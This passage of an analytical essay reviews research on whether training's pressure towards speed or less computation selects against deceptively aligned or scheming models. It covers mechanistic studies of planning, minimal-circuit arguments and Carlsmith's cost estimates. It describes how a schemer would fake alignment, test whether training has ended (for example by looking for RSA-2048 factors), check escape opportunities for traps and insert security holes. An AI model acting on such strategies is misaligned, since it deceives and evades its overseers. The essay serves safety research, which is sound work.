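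So the network seems to process candidate moves in parallel, which takes no more serial steps than processing one. This is closer to search in Vendrov's sense, but it is partly due to the architecture. The network's last stage scores each move from the numbers stored at its start and end squares, so moves between different squares would tend to use different features anyway.

One of Lin and colleagues' examples also shows how much the network differs from a systematic search. White could give checkmate in one move, but the network gave that move a probability of only 29% and preferred another at 36%. When the researchers removed a white pawn irrelevant to the mate, the probability of the mating move rose to 92%. A program that checked every legal move for mate would have found it with or without the pawn. The researchers traced the mistake to features that gave too much weight to defence.

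*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports a related conflict. It repeated the look-ahead tests on "forgotten" puzzles to see whether look-ahead had failed or something else had overridden it. According to the subtitle, learned priors override look-ahead. A single forward pass can therefore contain both look-ahead and heuristics, and the heuristics sometimes determine the output.

These results count against a strong form of Vendrov's claim, since gradient descent did produce look-ahead in a transformer with a fixed budget. A weaker form could still hold, in which training favours heuristics where they work well, because Jenner and colleagues deliberately chose positions where heuristics would not work well. To test whether competition for limited capacity favours heuristics, one could train networks of several widths on the same games and see whether look-ahead disappears before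 heuristics do as width decreases.

### Planning in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level impossible. Several groups have studied a small recurrent network that learned the game by trial and error, without being given a simulator of the game or a search algorithm. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move, for a total of nine layers of sequential computation. It can also carry a plan from one move to the next.

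Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained simple classifiers to predict, from the network's internal numbers, where it would move and where it would push each box. The predictions formed connected routes, which grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Several routes grew at once, and the network sometimes dropped a route that turned out to be blocked. Bush and colleagues described this as parallel search from both ends.

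They also built levels with a short route and a long one, then altered the network's internal numbers to favour the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the agent took the long route in 99% of the levels where they altered its own path, and pushed a box along the long route in 81% of the levels where they altered the box's path. Random changes of the same size succeeded in 28% and 4% of levels, respectively. The routes represented in the network were therefore guiding the agent's behaviour.

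Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism from the weights of a similar network. Some of the numbers stored for each square represent a direction in which a box there will move. Small filters extend a route from one square to the next. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along the route and erase its last few steps, so that another route can form. When routes conflict, the one with the strongest activity suppresses the others.

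Building a route from both ends saves serial steps. If each update extends the route by one square per end, connecting a box to a target 12 squares away takes 12 updates from one end but six from both. The nine layers available for one move are enough for six updates but not for 12. The network updates every square at the same time, so planning for four boxes need not take longer than planning for one.

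Whether this counts as search again depends on the definition. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, required a search to generate several plans, evaluate their predicted outcomes, and select the highest-valued one. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not do this. They could not find any internal estimate of how good a plan was, and the levels where A* had to examine the most positions were not the ones where extra thinking time helped most. Later work found that routes compete with one another, which makes the network look more like it is searching, but the strength of a route's activity may not be a prediction of how well the route will work.

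The 2024 study is also a rare case of training with a real time penalty. The agent lost 0.1 points for every move and gained 10 for completing a level. Each move also gave it nine more layers of computation, and it sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level before making a push it could not undo. Its plans changed 60% faster while it circled than at other times. Six extra moves lose 0.6 points, so they raise the expected score if they increase the chance of completing the level by more than about six percentage points. Training under a time penalty produced a slower procedure because the penalty was small compared with the benefit of a better plan.

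### Searching a graph in parallel

The clearest examples of search with few serial steps come from graph connectivity. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) reports that transformers can learn this task if the training distribution is right. For each point, the trained models stored a set of other points it could reach, and they merged these sets from layer to layer instead of following one path at a time. This method explained the models' answers on almost all examples.

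In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, each layer doubles the distance a set covers, so seven layers are enough to connect points 128 links apart. *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (2024) proves that sufficiently wide transformers can also find shortest paths with a number of layers that grows only logarithmically with the size of the graph.

This again requires more parallel work. The standard way to merge the sets for *n* points takes about *n*³ multiply-adds each time, so Vendrov's budget of 100 million per step would be enough for about 460 points. Even the longest path among that many points needs only nine doublings, so the network would reach its limit on arithmetic per step with 41 of its 50 serial steps unused. The constraint here is arithmetic per step rather than speed, so Vendrov was right to focus on the resources that search takes from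 other computations.

In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026), Ma and Sojoudi proved that a transformer with *k* ≥ 3 layers can be given weights that let it look 1 + 2^(*k*−3) links ahead when it decides which branch to follow. Ten layers give 129 links, and each further layer almost doubles the distance. This result does not show that training finds such weights.

They proved that an idealised form of gradient descent, given suitable examples, can train a two-layer transformer to carry out depth-first search on graphs it has never seen. This search follows one branch until it reaches a dead end, then goes back and tries another. The transformer writes down each point it visits, so each forward pass only has to choose the next one. Exploring 50 points and backing out of every dead end can take almost 100 such choices. At two layers per choice, that is nearly 200 layers of computation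 in sequence.

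## Checking the argument that deception is too slow to be selected

Pressure towards speed might count against deception even if it doesn't count against search. A deceptively aligned model has to work out that it should do well in training before it does so, while an honest model with the same abilities only has to do well. Hubinger's *Musings on the Speed Prior* describes planning to be deceptive as "one step removed" from planning how to accomplish the intended goal.

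*Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* (2022), an essay on penalising computation during training, puts the argument in its most general form. It defines misbehaviour as using computation on something that doesn't improve performance on the training tasks, such as scheming or checking whether training has ended. For every program that misbehaves, one can imagine a second that does the same useful work and leaves out the rest. The second program performs just as well and computes less, so a training process that favours less computation should favour it, provided the process can find it.

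This reasoning works for programs that stop when they have finished. In a fixed-compute network, leaving out the scheming saves no arithmetic, because the hardware still runs the units that would have done it. The argument therefore has to rely on some other disadvantage of scheming, and its published versions differ on which one.

### The smallest circuit for a task

In 2018, Paul Christiano asked in *Open question* whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon", an older word for a learned procedure with goals of its own. Christiano suspected that it could not. Suppose part of a circuit computes whether predicting well would serve the circuit's goals, and the answer is always yes. An engineer could replace that part with a fixed "yes". The new circuit would be smaller, make the same predictions, and never be able to decide to stop predicting well.

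This is hard to turn into a proof because the parts of a circuit can be thoroughly intertwined. If someone has scrambled the circuit cryptographically, no efficient procedure can convert it into the smaller one. A smaller circuit may still exist, but the proof can't rely on constructing it efficiently. Christiano did not think the question mattered much in itself, since realistic training methods have a strong bias towards simplicity, but he expected that answering it would help with more important problems.

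In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues made the broader conjecture that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit for a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. A deceptively aligned model is one kind of mesa-optimizer, so the conjecture would rule out deception along with every other case of learned search towards an objective.

Any claim that deception is too slow to be selected has to exclude tasks that require deception. For example, even the smallest circuit that accurately predicts a bluffing poker player has to reproduce the bluffs. *Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022* therefore considers only tasks that do not require deception. It conjectures that, among programs that perform equally well on such tasks, the fastest is not deceptive, whichever of several measures of speed is used.

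### Hubinger's construction

In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), Hubinger argued that a minimal circuit could be deceptive. He reasoned that the quickest way to find a model may not produce the one that runs fastest, much as a programmer in a hurry may write slow code.

The construction describes each task T by its possible states and actions, the chances of starting in each state, the way actions change the state, and the rewards. V_T(π) is the total reward that a circuit π can expect on task T. The argument then runs as follows:

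1. Take a collection of tasks so varied that the smallest circuit with an average score of at least B solves them by learning. Given some labelled pictures, for instance, it trains a model on them and uses that model to label new ones. Call this circuit π_learn.
2. Suppose that on one of the tasks, T_bad, the learning inside π_learn produces a deceptive model, which π_learn then runs.
3. Combine all *n* tasks into a single task T*. Each episode of T* draws one of the original tasks at random, with equal chances, and then continues exactly as that task would.
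4. The expected score of any circuit on T* is then its average score on the originals: V_T*(π) = (1/n) × (the sum of V_T(π) over the *n* tasks).
5. So a circuit scores at least B on T* exactly when it averages at least B on the collection, and the smallest such circuit is π_learn in both cases.
6. Some episodes of T* come from T_bad, and in those episodes π_learn runs a deceptive model. The smallest circuit for the single task T* is therefore deceptive.

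The algebra is correct, but the conclusion depends mostly on the first two steps. A commenter pointed out that the proof uses no property of deception, so one could replace "deceptive" with any other description of a circuit's behaviour. The proof doesn't use the assumption about learning either. It proves that if the smallest circuit for some collection of tasks is deceptive on one of them, some single task also has a deceptive smallest circuit. Hubinger agreed that the proof applies to more than deception, and replied that the story about learning was there to make the assumptions plausible.

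Another commenter doubted the first step, because if a circuit uses gates to find a good policy, a smaller circuit might contain that policy from the start. This is Christiano's original intuition applied to removing the search instead of the scheming. In the extreme case, the circuit would be a huge table of stored answers.

Hubinger answered that a table grows with the number of problems, while a learning algorithm does not. Suppose the learning circuit takes a million gates and each problem adds 1,000 gates to the table. The table is smaller for fewer than 1,000 problems and larger for more. This deals with plain tables, but the commenter had in mind a set of good heuristics with a test to decide which to apply. Hubinger gave the example of finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function, where it is hard to see what could beat gradient descent. The first step looks reasonable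 for tasks like that, but nobody knows whether the smallest circuit learns for most tasks.

In the second step, Hubinger used "deceptive" loosely, for any model that generalizes in a way that causes a malign failure, whether or not it performs well in training as a means to another goal. The reason to expect such failures is that a quick search tends to find whatever is easiest to specify, and the simplest capable programs may be optimizers with the wrong objectives. Applying a preference for small circuits to π_learn does not guarantee that π_learn will apply the same preference to the models it finds. Hubinger called this the problem of "forwarding the guarantee".

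A later commenter on *Open question* accepted the construction as "a reasonably convincing negative answer" but suggested a way round it. If developers have a search method that is both safe and competitive, and the people who evaluate the model's answers understand why it is safe, they will trust its answer more when a safe internal search and an unsafe one disagree. This gives the model an incentive to use the safe method internally too. The commenter hoped this would work but did not show that it does.

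Christiano's question, the 2019 conjecture and Hubinger's construction all compare circuits of different sizes and define the smallest as the winner. Gradient descent doesn't compare sizes, because the size of the network is fixed.

The closest thing to circuit size inside a fixed network is capacity share, the fraction of the network's capacity that a procedure uses. Belrose's objection to circuit priors does not apply to it. A deceptive procedure might need a larger share than an honest one, but a result about minimal circuits would be relevant to training only if training strongly favoured procedures that use little capacity. In the experiments on modular addition, whether it did depended on the optimizer.

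### Shavit's three programs

Shavit's *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* compares running times instead of circuit sizes. It sets out three programs that share a general routine for choosing actions that serve a goal:

- The **fast honest** program stores a goal that is a good stand-in for what its trainers want, and pursues it.
- The **simple deceptive** program stores the simplest possible goal. In every episode, it works out that passing training would help it pursue that goal later, works out what its trainers want, and does that.
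- The **fast deceptive** program stores both goals and a test for whether training has ended. For example, it might look for the factors of RSA-2048, a number so large that trainers could not produce them to fool it. Until the test succeeds, it behaves like the honest program.

Let M be the description length of the shared routine, G that of the stand-in goal, S that of the simplest goal and D that of the test. Let T be the honest program's running time, R the time needed to work out the trainers' goal and the reason for pursuing it, and *d* the time needed for the test.

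| Program | Description length | Running time in training |
|---|---|---|
| Fast honest | M + G | T |
| Simple deceptive | M + S | T + R |
| Fast deceptive | M + G + S + D | T + d |

The fast deceptive program is longer and slower than the honest one, though perhaps only slightly, so neither a simplicity bias nor a speed bias would favour it. The simple deceptive program is shorter than the honest one if S is less than G, but it takes longer to run. If each unit of time counts as much as λ bits of description, the two biases together favour the honest program when λR > G − S.

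Shavit expected the honest program to win for most reasonable values of λ, reasoning that storing a fact is usually more efficient than rediscovering it by search, which involves considering several wrong candidates. Chess programs offer some support, since matching a few years of improvements to their heuristics would take an exponential increase in computing power. Shavit called the intuition vague and invited others to test it.

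The formal speed priors penalise running time much less than this argument needs. If an honest program's goal takes 20 more bits to specify than the simplest goal, the variant that Filan and colleagues proposed favours the honest program only if rediscovering its goal makes the deceptive program more than a million times slower. A few steps of reasoning will not slow a program down nearly that much.

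A commenter raised a different problem, that a capable model may easily work out what its trainers want, which would make R small. Shavit replied that an honest program could also store an instruction to find out what the trainers want and do it. This would shorten the honest program too, and it would still skip the reasoning about why obeying serves some further goal. The reply is good, but it leaves a much smaller difference in runtime for a speed bias to act on. Both programs would take time to identify the trainers' goal, and the deceptive program's only extra step would be the short inference from "I want X" to "I should do well here".

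Another commenter doubted that learned models contain a general routine that can be given different goals. Shavit did not expect learned models to look like these programs either, and used the programs only to illustrate the trends.

A network with a fixed number of layers caps the number of serial steps, so a program's running time matters only if it exceeds that cap. Suppose that the honest program needs 30 serial steps and the simple deceptive program needs 40. A cap of 35 steps excludes the deceptive program. A cap of 50 admits both, and a bias towards short descriptions would favour the deceptive one. To exclude only the deceptive program, developers would need to set the cap at 30 or more but below 40.

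Shavit's method of gradually adding rollouts tries to do this. Suppose each rollout allows 12 steps, and the honest program needs three rollouts. Training then stops at 36 steps, which excludes a deceptive program that needs 40 steps but not one that needs 35. *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* raises the same worry about jumps in the available computation. Smaller jumps would help, but no cap on serial steps can exclude extra reasoning that runs in parallel with other work and doesn't lengthen the longest chain of steps.

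Shavit also limited the argument to which finished programs a training method favours. A model might learn a slightly wrong goal early on, realise it is in training, and then start to protect that goal. Deception could arise this way even if an honest program would have been both faster and simpler.

### Hubinger's comparison of honest and deceptive models

*How likely is deceptive alignment?* considers two cases. In the first, training runs can end in very different models depending on what each learns early. The likelihood of deception then depends on the steps that lead to it, and Hubinger sets speed aside. In the second, training reliably converges on whatever model its biases favour, so speed matters.

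Hubinger compared three types of model that understand the world equally well and perform perfectly in training. An internally aligned model has the intended goal written into its weights. A corrigibly aligned model has a pointer to the goal, such as an instruction to find out what certain people want and do it. A deceptively aligned model has an unrelated long-term goal and does what its trainers want as a means to that goal.

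Hubinger thought the deceptive model would win on simplicity, because it can have almost any long-term goal, including a very simple one, but that deceptive models "just lose out" on speed. The internally aligned model can act on its goal directly, and the corrigibly aligned model needs perhaps a little more time to follow its pointer. The deceptive model needs at least a couple of extra steps to get from its own goal to the trainers' goal.

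An audience member asked whether the deceptive model would also be strictly more complex. Hubinger said it would not, but that it would have to use strictly more compute. The model works out the intended goal as it runs, so a description of that goal appears in its activations (the numbers a network computes for a particular input) and need not appear in its weights.

The distinction between weights and activations is useful, but the claim about compute is true only of what each algorithm would need if run on its own. If all three models have the same architecture, they perform the same amount of arithmetic, and the deceptive model can only use a larger share of it for reasoning that the others skip. It also matters a lot whether speed acts as a hard cap or a soft bias, although Hubinger thought the argument would work in both cases ("either way is fine"). A soft bias could penalise a couple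 of extra steps in a model of any depth. A hard cap would exclude them only if the developers had matched the depth almost exactly to what the model needs, to within about 2% for a model that needs 100 layers.

Hubinger saw "some real hope" in the speed comparison, but not much, because a bias towards speed seemed "extremely uncompetitive" given the success of bigger models and the double descent results. On this view, enough speed pressure would work against deception, but developers won't apply that much. In a fixed-compute network, it is doubtful that the pressure exists at all.

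### Storing the conclusion

A deceptive model might not have to repeat its reasoning every time. *Musings on the Speed Prior* points out that a model with memory could store its conclusion about what its trainers want, so that deception would add only the time needed to look it up. Shavit agreed that memory lasting from one episode to the next would weaken the speed argument, because the time spent working something out once would be spread over every later episode, and therefore recommended that developers avoid giving models such memory.

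Carlsmith replied that a stored conclusion also takes up space. Keeping "do well in training" in the weights may need the same sort of space as storing a goal, in which case the deceptive model loses some or all of the advantage it had from a simpler goal. An external memory might be different, since a file doesn't use up the network's parameters, but the model would still need some way to find the entry and act on it.

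Where the model stores the conclusion also determines what the model saves by storing it. If a transformer finishes the reasoning in layer 10 while processing the first token, attention can retrieve the result for later tokens, but only from layer 11 onwards, because attention in each layer reads what earlier layers have produced. This frees units, since the later tokens do not have to repeat the work, but it does not make the result available any earlier in the forward pass. A conclusion stored in the weights could be available from the first layer. So could one that the model has written into its text, apart from the steps needed to read it.

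Carlsmith also raised the possibility that a model with the stored conclusion might stop being deceptive. Once "do well in training" drives the model's behaviour directly, gradient descent might fix it in place and remove the goals that originally led to it. The model would then treat doing well in training as a goal in itself, which might still be the wrong goal but would no longer be a means to a hidden one.

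Some of the reasoning is also harder to store. A model can reuse the conclusion that it should perform well, but it has to keep reassessing whether now is a good time to stop.

### Carlsmith's estimate of the cost

Carlsmith gives the most careful account of what the extra reasoning involves. A schemer, which for Carlsmith is a model that performs well in training in order to gain power later, may have to do three things that other models don't:

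- It has to decide to perform well, by reasoning from its long-term goal to the value of surviving training unchanged.
- It has to check whether it has a real chance to escape or take over, as opposed to a trap that its developers have set.
- It may try to undermine its developers while they still control it, for instance by adding security holes to the code it writes, and then it has to avoid being caught.

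Carlsmith thought the decision to perform well could be easy for a sophisticated model. Checking for opportunities seemed harder, especially if developers monitor the model closely. Carlsmith compared this checking to deciding whether to break the law in a surveillance state where the police constantly set traps and control much of what you hear. Early undermining would be harder still, but a schemer doesn't need to do it. Undermining also directly lowers reward whenever it departs from what training rewards, and this loss is unrelated to speed.

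Carlsmith estimated how much compute a model would use just to decide to perform well. The example is a network with 1,000 layers and fewer than 10,000 serial steps per input. The decision takes at least ten steps, and the model does not begin working towards reward until it has decided. Carlsmith wrote that this reasoning uses about 0.1% of the compute that could have gone to getting reward.

But ten steps out of 10,000 is a share of depth. The share of compute also depends on how much of the network's width the reasoning ties up while it runs:

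share of compute = share of depth × share of width.

Carlsmith's figure is right if all other work has to stop during the reasoning, because the whole width is then unavailable for ten steps. If the reasoning takes up 1% of the width while everything else continues, it uses 0.1% × 1% = 0.001% of the compute, a hundred times less.

In a network with a trillion parameters that runs 10,000 steps in 1,000 layers, ten steps amount to one layer, or about a billion parameters if the layers are equal in size.

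| | All other work waits | Reasoning takes 1% of the width |
|---|---|---|
| Share of serial steps | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Parameters unavailable for the task | 1 billion | 10 million |
| Share of compute unavailable for the task | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Execution cost per token | 2 trillion operations | 2 trillion operations |

The execution cost is the same in both columns, and it would be the same for a model that did no scheming at all.

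The reasoning may not even delay the answer. Suppose that deciding to perform well takes *s* steps, understanding the task takes *u* steps, and composing the answer takes *a* steps. If the model does these in order, it needs *s* + *u* + *a* steps. If it decides while it is still working out what the task is, it needs only max(*s*, *u*) + *a*. With *s* = 10 and *u* = 500, the decision adds no serial steps. A model could even prepare a good answer while it is still deciding whether to give it. It would have little reason to wait for the decision, since during training it would nearly always decide to give the answer.

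Carlsmith anticipated much of this and called the calculation "very initial and hazy". Carlsmith warned that it might not apply to models that do the reasoning in parallel with useful work, have more recurrent processing, or have a memory that saves them from deciding again on every forward pass. The second column illustrates the caveat about parallel processing with numbers. The 1% is an assumption, and nobody has measured how wide such reasoning would be.

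### The saving from a simpler goal

Carlsmith asked whether the disadvantages of scheming outweigh the benefit of a simpler goal. To estimate that benefit, Carlsmith supposed that a trillion-parameter model uses at most 1% of its parameters to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters, or 0.0001% of the total. A schemer whose goal took almost no space could therefore save at most about a million parameters.

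By Carlsmith's figures, the reasoning uses 1,000 times the amount saved. If the reasoning is confined to 1% of the width, it uses ten times the amount saved, and at 0.1% of the width the two amounts are equal. In an ordinary transformer, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication per token, so both amounts are shares of the same parameters. Comparing "compute" with "parameters" is therefore less odd than it may sound.

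The million-parameter figure is probably far too high, though. A schemer has to understand what its trainers want, so it needs the concept of honesty whether or not honesty is its goal. It saves only the difference between the parameters needed to point to one concept as a goal and those needed to point to another. Carlsmith estimated that a model could distinguish among 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a quadrillion, with 50-bit labels. At one parameter per bit, a simpler goal would save at most about 50 parameters. Even reasoning that takes up 10 million parameters would use far more than that.

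So the recalculation does not overturn Carlsmith's conclusion that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning outweighs the advantage of the simpler goal. But it makes the absolute size of that disadvantage much less certain, and this size determines whether training can select against it.

### Losing reward or being slow

Carlsmith distinguished two ways the extra reasoning could affect training. It could lower the model's reward by using resources that would otherwise improve its answers. Or gradient descent could be biased towards speed independently of reward, and so favour the faster of two models that perform equally well.

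In a fixed-compute network, scheming loses reward only if it uses capacity that would have improved the answers, so a schemer with idle units and spare layers can reason for ten steps without making its answers worse. An independent bias towards speed could act even without a shortage of capacity, but it would need a mechanism that penalises serial steps, and weight decay, the usual candidate, does not.

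Carlsmith mentioned a related argument about how a model divides its capacity, rather than about speed. In the example, two equally capable people stack bricks for a million years. One loves stacking bricks, while the other does it for money to spend on paperclips. The one who loves it may do better because of many small habits and preferences about bricks, whereas the other keeps reasoning from a distant goal. Similarly, a model whose capacity goes entirely into heuristics for its task might outperform a schemer. Carlsmith considered this argument speculative and gave it little weight.

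### Slack and very small differences

Whether training can select against such an inefficiency also depends on slack, which is how far training leaves small differences in performance uncorrected. If a model wastes a small part of its capacity, training will remove that waste when there is little slack, but the waste can persist indefinitely when there is a lot. Carlsmith noted that the effects of other choices, such as how early developers stop training or how much space a model has for written reasoning, could easily hide differences of 0.1% of compute or 0.0001% of parameters.

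A simple model shows how quickly small differences become hard to act on. Gradient descent estimates the slope of the loss from a random batch of examples at each step. Let *g* be the average slope that favours freeing the capacity used for scheming, and σ the typical random variation in that slope from batch to batch. After K steps with learning rate η, the steady push has moved the weights by ηgK, while the random variation has moved them by about ησ√K. The steady push becomes the larger of the two when

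K > (σ/g)².

Suppose that for a 0.1% difference in compute, the noise is 1,000 times the slope. The push then takes about a million steps to stand out from the noise. If the slope is proportional to the difference in compute, a 0.001% difference makes the slope 100 times smaller, and the push takes about 10 billion steps to stand out. These totals are only illustrative, because the calculation treats the batches as independent and the slope as constant. But in general, making the difference 100 times smaller makes the required training 10,000 times longer.

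To find out whether training could select against scheming on these grounds, researchers would need several measurements:

- How many units the reasoning occupies, and which other computations have to wait for it.
- How much the loss would fall if those units were free. Researchers could estimate this by training otherwise identical networks with slightly less capacity.
- How much the loss varies between runs that differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the examples.
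- Whether removing the reasoning a little at a time lowers the loss at each stage.

Gradient descent could fail the last of these tests even if the honest model would eventually do better. A schemer's reasoning connects its goal to its good behaviour. Weakening that connection without replacing it could make the model perform worse, so gradient descent might keep it. The change to an honest model would be easier if the model already had a direct tendency to do well, which gradient descent could strengthen as the schemer's reasoning weakened. Carlsmith's stored conclusion could provide such a tendency.

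Slack also weakens the argument from simplicity. If a training process can't respond to a difference of 10 million parameters, it can't respond to a difference of 50 parameters. Carlsmith guessed that the speed disadvantage of scheming outweighs its simplicity advantage, but thought both could be too small to affect the outcome of training. In that case, the probability one gives to scheming depends on one's prior beliefs.

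Developers can try to make the difference larger. Carlsmith suggested putting models under more time pressure and setting traps that are harder to recognise. A tighter cap on depth would do little about reasoning that runs in parallel, but better traps could force a schemer to use much more of the network. If checking for a trap took 10% of the width for 500 of the 1,000 layers, it would use 5% of the compute, which is 5,000 times the 0.001% in the earlier example. A schemer could avoid most of this computation by waiting for an opportunity that was obviously not a trap. Carlsmith pointed out, however, that such an opportunity might not come before the model's own work had helped humans bring AI under control.

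## Checking speed claims when the model chooses how long to run

Carlsmith's estimate is for a schemer's reasoning within a single forward pass, where it uses no extra electricity. Many current models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each token takes another forward pass, and the text stops when the model produces an end token. The weights influence when that happens, so what the model has learned affects how many passes the hardware runs and how much computation it does in total.

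The 12-layer example network performs about 75 million operations per token, not counting attention's comparisons. Writing 200 tokens therefore takes about 15 billion operations, and writing 2,000 takes about 150 billion. Including the comparisons raises the totals to about 16 billion and 200 billion, so the longer text takes roughly 13 times as many operations.

### How a length penalty creates selection pressure

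Even when a model's runtime depends on its weights, runtime affects training only if something in training responds to it. Reasoning models get much of their skill from reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to the same problem and a program gives each answer a score, called its reward. The update makes the tokens in answers with above-average rewards more likely and those in answers with below-average rewards less likely.

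Suppose a model writes four correct answers, one with 200 tokens and three with 2,000. If the reward depends only on correctness, all four score 1. None is above average, so the update does not favour the short one.

The simplest length penalty, which *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes, gives a correct answer the reward

1 − γℓ,

where ℓ is the number of tokens and γ is a small constant. Wrong answers get zero. With γ = 0.0001, the four answers no longer tie:

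| | The 200-token answer | Each 2,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for correctness alone | 1 | 1 |
| Reward with the length penalty | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Penalised reward minus the average of the other three | +0.18 | −0.06 |

This is a penalty rather than a cap, because every extra token lowers the reward. Long reasoning can still earn more if it is accurate enough. If short reasoning is right 70% of the time, its average reward is 0.7 × 0.98, or about 0.69, and long reasoning earns more if it is right at least 86% of the time.

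The strength of the penalty can matter less than one would expect under a widely used method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation. With the rewards in the table, the short answer gets +1.73 and each long one −0.58. Making γ ten times smaller leaves these values unchanged, because the differences between rewards and the standard deviation shrink equally. But if one of the long answers is wrong, the difference between right and wrong accounts for most of the standard deviation. With the smaller γ, the gap between the short answer and a correct long one is then only 0.04, compared with 2.31 when every answer is correct. A mild penalty can therefore strongly favour short answers on problems the model always solves, while having little effect on the rest.

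*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) notes that reinforcement learning tends to lengthen models' outputs and so increase the computation they require. This is a problem for the general claim that training favours speed. Even where the weights can change how long a model runs, training that doesn't penalise computation has tended to make it reason for longer.

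### A published penalty and its effects

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, gave each correct answer the reward

1 − α σ((ℓ − m)/s),

and each wrong answer zero. Here *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of correct answers to the same problem, and α, which is at least 0 and less than 1, sets the strength of the penalty. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With α = 0.2, a correct answer of average length gets 0.90, one that is a standard deviation shorter gets 0.95, and one that is a standard deviation longer gets 0.85. However long a correct answer is, it still scores more than a wrong one. And because the formula compares answers to the same problem, a hard problem that needs long reasoning does not count against the model.

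A reasoning model with 7 billion parameters was trained this way for only 100 steps of reinforcement learning. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, it then used about 50% fewer tokens with similar accuracy. On the harder MATH problems, it used 30% fewer and lost 1% in accuracy. On AIME, a difficult competition for high-school students, it used 16% fewer and did slightly better.

So training can select for less computation at run time when the objective penalises it. The savings were largest on easy problems, and Arora and Zanette explain that a model trained this way stops once it has a correct answer instead of solving a simple sum by several methods. In such cases, the model produces a shorter text by skipping computation that it performed when writing the longer one.

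A limit on length has a different effect. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) gave no reward to answers above a fixed length and no bonus for answers shorter than that. With their full training method and a limit of 4,000 tokens, the model's answers shortened quickly, then gradually lengthened until they reached the limit, as one would expect of a cap. Without a step that discards problems the model always solves or always fails, its answers settled at about 2,000 tokens. They attributed this to overfitting on easy problems, so even a model that stays well below a cap may not have a general preference for speed. The full method cut output by over 70% without losing accuracy.

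Shorter reasoning can also be more accurate. Nohara and colleagues trained several models with penalties of different strengths and found that accuracy often peaked at an intermediate length. One model solved 24.7% of the AIME 2024 problems using about 6,600 tokens per answer. With no penalty, it used over 12,000 tokens and solved only 19.5%. When the researchers sampled many answers to each problem, the most common answer was right more often as the reasoning grew longer, but individual answers differed from it more often. A penalty that is too blunt does lower accuracy. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a penalty on total length cut reasoning by over 56% but lowered accuracy on a set of MATH problems by 3.9%, apparently because it removed steps the model needed.

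### Models that choose how many times to loop

The amount of computation can also vary from one token to the next. A recurrent-depth model runs the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. If developers set the number of rounds, the amount of arithmetic is fixed. With adaptive stopping, the network computes a stopping score after each round and stops once the score passes a threshold, so the weights help determine the amount of arithmetic. If each round runs four layers of the example network, stopping after two rounds takes about 50 million operations and stopping after ten takes about 250 million. A penalty per round would favour stopping early. It would also come closer than a penalty per token to penalising serial steps, because each round starts from the result of the last. But a network could still fit several steps into one round or do nothing useful in another.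 Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a news report that OpenAI's Astra model would use recurrent depth. Recurrent depth makes the amount of arithmetic depend on the weights only when the model also has a learned stopping rule.

### Why tokens do not measure steps

Even when network runtime varies, it is not the same as the length of the learned procedure. We can count tokens to find out how many times the network ran, but not how much of the procedure each run carried out.

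Suppose the example network has to find the parity of 64 bits, writing down a running result. It could do one XOR per pass and write a new result after every bit. Or it could take in eight bits per pass and perform eight XORs in successive layers before writing the result. The second method uses eight of the 12 layers for XORs and leaves four for fetching the bits.

| | A result after every bit | A result after every eight bits |
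|---|---|---|
| Tokens written | 64 | 8 |
| Execution cost, ignoring attention's comparisons | 4.8 billion operations | 0.6 billion operations |
| Hidden units used in each pass | 2 | 16 |
| XORs in sequence | 64 | 64 |

A length penalty would strongly favour the second method, which needs an eighth of the tokens and an eighth of the arithmetic, even though both methods perform the same chain of 64 XORs. The penalty would select for packing more steps into each pass, which the network can do because the first method leaves most of its layers idle.

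Extra tokens can also add computation without allowing a longer chain of steps. Suppose a prompt contains a problem followed by meaningless filler, such as the numbers from 1 to 300. The network runs a pass for each filler token, and it can use those passes to work on the problem. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, explained that each of these passes can use information from earlier tokens, and that the pass producing the answer can then use their results. Filler placed before the problem would not help, because a pass cannot use information from later tokens.

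But filler tokens do not carry results from the last layer back to the first, so the longest chain from problem to answer in the example network is still 12 layers. A written chain of thought does, because the model feeds each word it chooses back in at the first layer. A hundred reasoning tokens therefore allow about 1,200 layers in sequence, whereas a hundred filler tokens allow only 12, with a hundred more places to work in parallel.

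Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* adapts a depth measure from Brown-Cohen and colleagues. The original measure does not depend on the number of tokens either. If people can interpret the written tokens, a shorter chain of thought has the same depth as a longer one from the same network.

### What models can do without writing it down

Early tests of filler gave mixed results. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that transformers could do as well with filler as with a chain of thought on certain tasks. But on ordinary questions and mathematics, commercial models of the time, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, scored the same with filler as when they answered directly. This left open whether larger models could use filler.

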